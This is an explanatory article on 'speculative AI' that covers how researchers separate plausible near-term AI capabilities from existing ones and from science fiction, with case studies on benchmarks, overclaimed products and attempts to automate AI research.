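# Speculative AI: how researchers identify probable AI developments that are not yet possible

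## What is speculative AI?

Speculative AI means developments in artificial intelligence that no current system achieves but that people expect for reasons they have stated and others can check. As of late 2026, one example is an AI system that conducts a whole research project by itself, from choosing the question to confirming the result. Nobody has shown that such a system works, but leading AI companies say they are building one, and researchers test how far the best models fall short. Speculative AI lies between products that people can use today and science fiction, in which writers need not explain how their machines would work.

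A development counts as speculative AI if it meets three conditions. First, no system does it yet. Second, someone has made a case that a system could do it, and others can check that case by repeating a calculation, running a test or inspecting a partial success. Third, it is expected soon enough to affect decisions that governments, companies or researchers are making today.

The automated researcher meets all three. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial of two frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a technique for training AI models. The technique had to match one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gains after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, and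 Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement. The trial used only one published technique for comparison, so it was a narrow test, but both models fell far short.

Smaller successes are part of the evidence that a system could one day succeed. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates research ideas, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so the result is better evidence that software can run the whole sequence than that it can run it well. OpenAI has set itself a target of March 2028 for a successful system, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. A company's target is a weak forecast, but if OpenAI met it, anyone who thinks such a system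 needs rules or safeguards would have less than eighteen months to prepare them.

Whether a kind of AI already exists depends on how precisely its capability is described, meaning what it can do on a given kind of task, how reliably, and with what help. Using the company's own figures, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reported that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps) finished an estimated 46% of research assignments of two to four hours without human help. AI that does research in this limited sense already exists, but AI that can run a research programme unsupervised does not.

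### Three uses of the word

Writers on AI use "speculative" in at least three ways, and some disagreements about the subject come from mixing them up.

The behavioural scientists Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) use "speculative" as a neutral term. *The Science Fiction Science Method* proposes experiments on how people would behave with future technologies, starting from a technology that is "not available yet, but is likely to become available". They apply the term to artificial wombs and government scoring of citizens as well as to AI.

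In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) uses "speculative AI" as a critical term for predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and the technological singularity. AGI would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass them. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress accelerates so sharply that human and machine intelligence merge. Grba defines speculation as "conceptualizing beyond the factual" and considers much of this talk vague and unfounded. His use of the term is narrower than the neutral one. Both can include AGI, but his would hardly cover a modest future product such as a lie detector for everyday conversation.

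In risk assessment, "speculative" can also be a rating of evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) calls a claim "speculative" when its supporting studies are too weak or too contradictory to support a judgement either way. This rating describes what researchers know, so one good study can change it. Speculative AI in the neutral sense remains speculative until a system actually does what was predicted, however strong the evidence beforehand.

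From here on the term has the neutral sense of Rahwan and colleagues, with the checkable case and the near date as added requirements.

### Possible, plausible and probable

Professional futurists sort futures by how well present knowledge supports them. They usually picture these futures as a cone, which is narrow at the present and widens over time as the range of outcomes grows. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces the diagram's origins. Henchey distinguished possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures in 1978. Taylor wrote of a "cone of plausibility" in 1990, and Hancock and Bezold drew Henchey's classes as a cone in 1994. Voros began using an early version in 2000 and has since added classes of his own.

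In Voros's cone of futures, a possible future might happen but depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, such as how to build a warp drive. A plausible future could happen given how people currently understand physical laws and social processes. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Voros puts a single "projected" future, the continuation of business as usual, at the centre of the cone. He puts "preposterous" futures, which people dismiss as ridiculous, beyond the possible ones. Preferable futures can come from any part of the cone because they depend on what people want.

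The words "possible", "plausible" and "probable" need more precise definitions when applied to AI. A development is possible if nothing known rules it out, plausible if a reasoned case supports it, and probable if someone judges it more likely than not within a stated time. The time limit matters because the same forecaster can think an automated researcher improbable by 2028 and probable by 2040. Speculative AI includes only developments that are at least plausible, because its definition requires a case that can be checked. Trends and forecasts then help researchers judge whether a particular development is also probable.

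Voros stresses that all of these are judgements people make at a given moment. The Apollo 11 moon landing passed through most of his classes, from preposterous to projected, before it became history. John Verdon, a reader commenting on Voros's account, objected that a probability makes sense only when one knows the full range of outcomes in advance, as with a die. He added that a cone suggests gradual change, whereas real change can be abrupt. His objection to probabilities is weaker against a forecast with a date and written conditions than against an unsupported percentage, because anyone can later count how often such forecasts came true.

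Researchers also study developments that they think improbable, partly because the consequences could be very large. Futurists call an event with a low probability and a very large impact a "wildcard". Its expected harm can be greater than that of a likely event. For example, if one development has an 80% chance of causing one unit of harm and another has a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units, the expected harm is 0.8 units for the first and 20 units for the second.

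People are also poor judges of what is improbable. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) notes that the history of AI is full of wrong guesses about which tasks would be easy for machines. He argues that no tool reliably predicts where the field will go, but that exploring a wide range of futures means fewer surprises. Voros goes further in The Voroscope's *On examining Preposterous! futures* (2015), calling the preposterous class perhaps the most important of all.

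Uuk and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific consensus is no reason to postpone protection against irreversible harm, and they treat weak evidence as a reason to gather more. They also concede that a society that tried to guard against every imaginable risk would exhaust its resources. Researchers therefore have to judge whether a risk is plausible before they calculate its expected harm. Otherwise, anyone could justify any study by imagining a large enough disaster.

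### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, made the standard argument for studying a technology's effects before it exists, even though they would be much easier to study afterwards. His best-known wording of the argument, which he set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (reproduced in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a society can still control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, control has become costly and slow.

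Rahwan and colleagues use genetically modified food as one example of what can go wrong when research starts late. Companies brought it to market in the 1990s without anticipating the public's concerns, and the opposition surprised both industry and policymakers. Some of the mistrust remains thirty years later. Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show that earlier experiments would have changed this history. But the episode did change research practice, and researchers polled the public about some uses of nanotechnology well before those uses became possible.

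A society can respond to the dilemma in two ways. It can try to learn about effects earlier, as the study of speculative AI does, or it can keep its decisions easy to reverse. Collingridge strongly emphasised the second. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, among them keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that tolerate error, and managing entrenchment. For instance, a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large, specialised plants.

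So the dilemma alone does not prove that forecasting is worthwhile. A government that can easily withdraw a permission or switch supplier can act first and correct mistakes later. Early study is worthwhile where reversal would be slow, expensive or impossible. Staying flexible also takes some foresight, because nobody can keep every option open and someone has to decide which ones matter.

For the same reason, the definition covers only developments that are expected soon. If a technology is many decades away, few decisions about it are urgent, and its eventual form is too uncertain for anyone to study its effects in detail.

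### Examples and their placing

Solving competition mathematics problems is a clear example of a capability that AI already has. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, after a silver-level 28 points in 2024. The table lists this capability with five other examples, classified by their status in late 2026.

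| Placing | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Solving Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level | Gemini Deep Think did so in 2025 within the contest's time limit, as Stanford HAI records |
| Existing | Driverless taxi service in a particular city | Waymo had deployed one in San Francisco by 2024, as Rahwan and colleagues note |
| Speculative | An AI system that conducts AI research without human help | Owen and Bye found models far short of it, but partial successes exist and OpenAI has set a date |
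| Speculative | Automated lie detection in wide everyday use | Rahwan and colleagues judged it almost within reach in 2025, given advances in language models |
| Fictional | The supersonic, self-driving flying cars of Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning* | They are so far from present capabilities, Rahwan and colleagues argue, that plausible specifications are hard to imagine |
| Fictional | The machine assassin that travels back in time in the *Terminator* films | Nobody has a design, a working part or a test for sending a machine into the past |

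Lie detection is a weaker fit for its row than the automated researcher. It is included because of general progress in language models, without an announced date or a measurement of how far current systems fall short. A reader who required both would remove it from the row.

Things are in the fictional rows because they lack evidence, and they may still be possible. A science-fiction story needs a novelty that readers can imagine within the world of the story. Hermann, a writer on science fiction whom Grba quotes, adds that the novelty need not be possible in the real world. A speculative development also needs a case that someone can check. If an engineer produced such a case for Palmer's cars, along with a date, the cars would move out of the fictional rows.

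### A boundary that moves

Driverless cars have already moved from speculative to existing technology. Rahwan and colleagues trace this progress using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from observed basic principles to proven operation in the intended setting. They put the vehicles of the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a driverless car race sponsored by the US military's research agency, at level 6. By 2015 several US states allowed tests on public roads, which the researchers rate at level 7 or 8. Between 2016 and 2018, when fully autonomous cars were still a prospect, the three researchers published surveys on whom such a car should spare in an unavoidable collision. The largest, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from people around the world. Waymo's San Francisco service then brought the technology to level 9.

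Self-driving cars stopped being speculative only in a particular form. In 2025, Rahwan and colleagues wrote that nobody could buy a fully autonomous vehicle and that such cars ran only in specific cities. Driverless taxis were operating in San Francisco, but a private car that could drive itself anywhere was still speculative.

The meaning of "AI" also changes, but for a different reason. According to a popular saying, artificial intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet. People usually attribute this to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, but he corrects the quotation in *CV*, a page of his own adages. Around 1970, he said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was describing people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. For example, after IBM's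 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the victory to brute-force calculation rather than intelligence.

Taken literally, the popular version would make all AI speculative forever, because each achievement would stop counting as AI once it was made. Defining speculative AI by task avoids this problem, because people can observe whether a taxi crosses San Francisco without a driver, however they define intelligence.

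The automated researcher may now be partway between speculative and existing AI. TechRadar reported estimates that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research assignments unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour assignments, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the gain may reflect a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026). In September, the company had also acknowledged that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, as Fortune (2026) reported.

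Tracing where ideas came from is harder than counting finished tasks. Infobae reports that the OpenAI staff who worked on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 18 November, they described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One staff member said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

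## How can we tell that a capability does not exist yet?

"No AI system can do this yet" is a factual claim that needs evidence, just like "this system can do it". If a company advertises something that its product cannot do, people may mistake a speculative development for an existing one. Testers may also conclude that a model lacks an ability it has, because they gave it poor tools or scored its answers incorrectly.

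### Capabilities that companies claim but do not have

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) examines 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a product sold as AI or as data-driven caused harm because it failed. The cases come from a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They show the different ways an advertised capability can be absent, but because they include only reported failures, they cannot show how often AI products fail. They also predate most of today's language-model products.

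Some products attempted tasks that no AI could do. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. Critics replied that appearance has no plausible connection with a tendency to commit crime, except through biases in who gets labelled a criminal. A more powerful model would not solve this problem, so the software is not an example of speculative AI.

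Other tasks were impossible only because developers lacked the data. Raji and colleagues include many predictive policing tools in this group, since nobody has accurate records of when and where all crimes happen. They point out that a task can be impossible for some developers but feasible for others. For instance, fragmented and miscoded health records hold back some medical AI in the United States, but a country with better records might not have this problem.

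In many cases the task was feasible but the developers did it badly, so their failure is weak evidence of what a competent team could have built. For example, Idaho built a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, but errors forced the developers to discard two-thirds of the records before they began.

Some companies have made false claims about what their products did. ScaleFactor, a start-up, said its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand.

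US prosecutors have since brought criminal charges over a similar claim. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the indictment of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). Customers could buy an item from an online shop with one tap, and Nate would choose the size, enter the payment details and confirm the order. Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, told investors that AI did all this except in unusual "edge cases". The prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but the prosecutors say it never consistently completed purchases.

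Saniger disputes these allegations and pleaded not guilty, as MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported. In June 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel described the case in *The First Real Test* (2026) as still in its early stages, with a status conference due on 5 November. The firm considers it the first case about false AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement.

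The alleged scheme worked because a completed purchase looks the same to the customer whether software or a person made it. Quinn Emanuel explains that the authorities also allege Nate prioritized investors' orders, so investors would have learned little from trying the app. The useful evidence was on an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate, and Saniger allegedly restricted access to it. Anyone who wants to know whether a system works without people therefore has to see how it produced its results, for example by reading its logs or counting human interventions.

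A company can also overclaim because its test is too simple. In 2018, Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. When outside researchers compared whole documents, showed judges the surrounding sentences and used expert translators as judges, the software no longer matched human translators. Raji and colleagues see this as a common pattern, in which a product does well on a simple, fixed test but much worse on the more varied material found in actual use.

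### Capabilities that tests miss

Testers can easily conclude that a language model lacks a capability it actually has, because they always test the model inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the harness is poor, the model may fail at tasks it could do with a better one.

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional, turn-based puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for the people who completed it. It therefore measures efficiency as well as success, and a score of 60% does not mean that the model solved 60% of the games.

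In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for the same model on the same private set of games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The higher score cost about $19,000 and the lower about $26,000.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. It provides all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore measures how well it plays when it has to manage its own memory, and people can compare that score fairly with those of other companies' models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and compress long conversations to fit in its working memory. Astra scored 99.9%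 with that help.

An earlier experiment shows how much memory matters. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined the poor results of GPT-5.6 Sol, a previous model. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

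OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also found a large difference between the two harnesses. ARC Prize now reports results from both. The gap also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness and 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness.

Mixing the two kinds of result gives a false picture of progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a very large improvement, so better memory settings do not explain all of Astra's success.

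Both of Astra's scores are correct, because they measure different capabilities. With memory support, Astra learns these games and plays most levels in fewer actions than the median person. It does this much less reliably when it has only its own notes. ARC Prize expects a true AGI to succeed with the Standard harness, and does not claim that Astra is an AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can handle the open-ended problems of ordinary life.

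A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. One genuine success proves that a system can do the task at least once under the test conditions, but a failure shows only that a particular model did not do it with the harness, budget and instructions it was given. Researchers can strengthen the case that a capability does not exist yet by trying other models and harnesses, allowing more time and money, and finding out where the attempts went wrong. They can never try everything, so "not yet possible" always means that serious attempts have failed so far.

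### Faulty tests

Sometimes a model does a task correctly but the test marks it wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check whether a model's solution works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audited problems made up 27.6% of the set, so at least 16% of the full set had faulty tests.

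The same audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, so a correct answer could come from memorization instead of programming skill. One benchmark can therefore understate a model's ability on some problems and overstate it on others, and nobody can correct the total score without checking each problem.

Tests that rely on human judges are unreliable in other ways. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses peer review, which several teams have used to test AI-written papers. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A developer can also easily generate many papers,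 submit them all and announce only the acceptances. One acceptance means very little if the number of submissions is unknown. The AI Scientist's workshop paper, described in the previous section, was one of three submissions, which is few enough for its acceptance to be interpreted.

### Technology readiness levels

A capability can also exist in a laboratory long before anyone can rely on it. Technology readiness levels, which NASA developed for space hardware and Rahwan and colleagues applied to driverless cars, measure how close a capability is to reliable use. The table illustrates each level with an invented app that buys things online without human help.

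| Level | What the developers have shown | The shopping app |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The basic principles hold | Models can read the text and buttons on a web page |
| 2 | They can describe a possible use | Engineers write down how a model could complete a checkout |
| 3 | An experiment supports the idea | A model fills in one checkout form correctly |
| 4 | The parts work together in a laboratory | Software finds an item, picks the size and pays in a mock shop |
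| 5 | The parts work together in realistic conditions | It copes with replicas of real shops, including pop-ups and errors |
| 6 | A prototype works in realistic conditions | A complete app buys goods from the replicas |
| 7 | A prototype works in the intended setting | Trial users buy goods from real shops |
| 8 | The finished system passes its final tests | The release version meets its reliability target across many shops |
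| 9 | The finished system works in ordinary use | Customers buy goods every day and no hidden workers step in |

Nate presented its app as a level 9 product. If the allegations are true, its AI never reached that level, even though customers received their goods.

The scale is awkward for AI because one technology can be ready for a narrow use and far from ready for a broad one. *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) therefore adds a second dimension, generality, which is the range of tasks and conditions a technology covers. It divides each technology into layers of increasing generality and gives each layer its own readiness level. On its charts, narrow versions tend to reach high levels while broad versions stay lower. Among driverless cars, for example, only taxi services in particular cities have reached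 level 9.

A readiness level doesn't show how often a system succeeds. An agent that finishes half its tasks and one that finishes 99% may both be in daily use, but only the second can safely work without supervision. This is one reason some researchers report separate figures for the length of tasks that models can complete at 50% and at 80% success.

### Can AI do research unsupervised?

Whether a capability exists depends on exactly which task is meant, as with the automated AI researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that AI was doing much more of their research, but neither claimed that it could do the whole job alone.

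OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system. When OpenAI classified its agents' text by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share.

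Fortune reported that the "automated AI researcher" OpenAI plans for March 2028 would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. But OpenAI says it wants this system to work under human supervision too, so meeting the target would not necessarily produce an unsupervised researcher.

The claim about the intern rests on OpenAI's own measurements. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and the analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Some of the company's other figures measure activity more than ability. By mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. This shows that the agents were used heavily, but slow or wasteful work would also raise the figure.

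Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used for this figure, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5, which would require Claude to identify a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

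Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large for small rating errors to explain. The exact percentage is less certain because it depends on where the raters draw the line between collaborating and leading.

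The impressions of staff who work with a model every day do not replace a test, even though those staff know the model well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

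Kirgis and colleagues published such a test in the summer of 2026. They obtained the central research questions of two papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the answers were not available to any model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differ from its training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, separate GPU credit and full web access. The scientists who wrote the papers then reviewed the agent's results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

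The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. The agents overcame every technical obstacle themselves except one bug in the harness, which the researchers patched. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

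The research itself was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but abandoned them after small and weak experiments. In the personas project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours and never found a new one in the remaining 110. It concluded in its paper that the kind of signal it was looking for did not exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

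The agents used AI reviewers to check their drafts. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to rethink the project.

These results, together with the companies' figures, give a fairly exact picture of what AI can and cannot do in research.

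| Task | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work for a research project, with little or no human help | Exists | Kirgis and colleagues observed it in both projects |
| Well-defined research tasks of up to a few days, under human direction | Exists, by the developer's account | OpenAI's measurements; many successes still needed human intervention |
| Most of a task from a general instruction, with a person supervising | Exists for some work, by the developer's account | Anthropic's figure of 26% |
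| A good answer to an open research question, without human guidance | Not shown | The original authors rejected both papers |
| The whole cycle from finding a problem to putting a solution into use, without people | Not shown | Anthropic reports none in the work it measured |

Kirgis and colleagues found that AI cannot yet do open-ended research, and they took several of the precautions that the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. They increased the model's reasoning effort after trial runs and gave both agents an extra day. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so the limit on model use does not explain their failures. The team also repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models. Sol used up its budget in just over two days, but it too ran weak experiments and made no new contribution.

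Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The researchers published the reviews and as much of the agents' work as they could, so that other experts can judge the evidence. Some faults needed little interpretation. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have meant rejection without review.

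Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Owen and Bye's trial, Fable 5's failure there is poor evidence about what it could do without them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's small gain is the more informative result.

Other evidence shows progress on the parts of research that are easiest to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. More recently, OpenAI's October figures showed agents finishing more assignments without help than in March. In both cases, however, someone other than the AI had chosen the question. GPT-6 Astra came out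 after Kirgis and colleagues published their results, so their trial cannot show whether newer models would do better on questions like the two they used.

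## What separates a feasible AI development from science fiction?

The literary scholar Darko Suvin called the imagined novelty at the centre of a science-fiction story its "novum". The scientific explanation for it only has to work within the story. Isaac Asimov's robots, for example, think with "positronic" brains. Physicists had discovered the positron a few years before he began the stories, but he never explains how it would produce thought. He didn't need to, because his subject was how robots would behave under a fixed set of rules.

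A feasibility argument has to include four things that Asimov could leave out: a function (what the system would do), a mechanism (how it would do it), the resources it would need, and a result that would show the argument is wrong. For instance, someone might argue that a language model with ordinary software tools could answer an open research question for $3,000 of model use. Kirgis and colleagues tested almost exactly that claim, and their agents failed. The claim that "AI will do research one day" has no mechanism, budget or date, so no experiment could count against it.

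### Four kinds of possibility

People who argue about whether a future AI is "possible" often mean different things by the word. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. It is technically possible if people can build it, and economically possible if someone can also afford to build and run it. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for 27 years, so supersonic airliners are technically possible, but airlines could not earn enough from them to replace the fleet.

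The table applies these distinctions to a communications satellite as engineers could have judged it in 1945, and to an AI system that does research without supervision.

| Kind of possibility | Relay satellite in 1945 | Unsupervised AI researcher in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Yes | Yes, unless the description demands an answer to every mathematical question |
| Physical | Yes, because a suitable orbit exists | Yes for work at a human level, because people do it |
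| Technical | Not yet, because the best rocket reached about a third of orbital speed | Not shown, because agents have failed at open research questions |
| Economic | Unknown | Unknown, because nobody knows what a reliable system would cost |

Many disputes about AGI come from treating an answer in one row as if it also settled the next. Evidence that physics allows a machine as capable as a person doesn't show that anyone knows how to build one, and a working prototype may still need more computing power or energy than anyone will pay for.

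### The human brain as an existing example

Human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so the laws of nature allow general intelligence. Alan Turing used a version of this argument in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948). He noted that engineers could already imitate small parts of a person, with microphones for ears and television cameras for eyes. In principle, they could keep replacing parts until they had a whole artificial person. Turing thought this would be a sure but hopelessly slow way to make a thinking machine, and he proposed instead to build a brain with little or no body and teach it.

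In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reasoned that the human brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it by copying its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the emulation would be an AI of at least human level. He concluded that human-level AI will exist unless something prevents it, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build it. He also argued that since evolution, a process with no understanding, produced human intelligence, engineers who understand their work should be able to match it.

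The weakest step is the claim that people will be able to make the copy. Biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, but a wiring diagram doesn't record how strongly each connection acts, which a simulation also needs. The argument from evolution has a different weakness. People could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence, so the fact that it did so on Earth is poor evidence of how difficult intelligence is to produce.

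An existing example can also be a poor guide to engineering. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release enormous energy, but it holds its fuel together by its own gravity, which no power station can do. Similarly, the brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, but not that language models or any other current design will achieve it.

Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument. Grba cites neuroscientists and others who regard intelligence and consciousness as biological phenomena that evolved in living bodies, and who deny that the same information processing would produce them regardless of the material. The philosopher John Searle made the related point that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people wet.

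The usual reply is that the argument concerns performance. Although a simulated storm gets nothing wet, a correct proof written by a simulated mathematician is a real proof. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) recounts that Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too ill-defined to settle, and replaced it with a test of whether a machine's performance could pass for a person's. Chalmers likewise defined intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of his argument. Speculative AI needs only this narrower claim about performance, because a capability is something a system can do. For example, Gemini Deep Think's Olympiad solutions earned their marks regardless of whether the model understood them.

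The reply fails against critics who think that biology matters to performance as well, such as Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, including a body, goals that arise from within, and symbols connected to experience of the things they refer to. He argues that progress on one requirement doesn't carry over to the others, and therefore that larger models alone will not produce AGI.

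Human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone can study, and it has many features that a machine might not need. An engineer who had seen only birds might have thought that flight required feathers. Bakshi tries to exclude such incidental features by keeping a requirement only if he judges that every general intelligence would need it and if two independent fields support it. Nobody can check that judgement against other kinds of general intelligence. But he also makes five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and to a result that would disprove it, so AI developers could refute parts of his case by building a system that produces one of those results.

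The brain is evidence only for abilities at about the human level. Grba criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for treating superintelligence as obviously plausible without explaining how it would arise. Chess programs far surpass people at one task, and a human-level system might gain a great deal from running faster or in many copies, but these arguments are separate from the one based on the brain and need their own evidence.

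### Designing what nobody can build yet

An engineer can sometimes show that a machine would work long before anyone has the tools to make it. K. Eric Drexler, who proposed factories that would assemble products from individual atoms, calls this "exploratory engineering". *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes his description of the field's subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that exploratory engineers design a product to learn what future manufacturing could produce, whereas ordinary engineers design one to make it.

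Drexler's main example is the space rocket. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that in the early twentieth century nobody had the expertise or metalworking techniques to build large aerospace vehicles. But the physics of rocket propulsion was well understood, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures, so those who studied the question were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

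Because exploratory engineers can't test a prototype, they leave wide safety margins. If a beam has to carry one tonne and the material could carry three, a moderate error in the estimate doesn't matter. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay defending this kind of work, limits it to simple designs that have conservative margins and rely on well-tested science. It adds that such a design shows that something is possible, but not whether anyone will choose to do it.

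Arthur C. Clarke, later famous for his science fiction, produced one of the best examples. His article "Extra-Terrestrial Relays" (Wireless World, October 1945) proposed using satellites to send radio and television around the world. At the right distance, a satellite above the equator orbits once in the time the Earth takes to turn, so it stays above the same spot and an aerial on the ground can point at it permanently.

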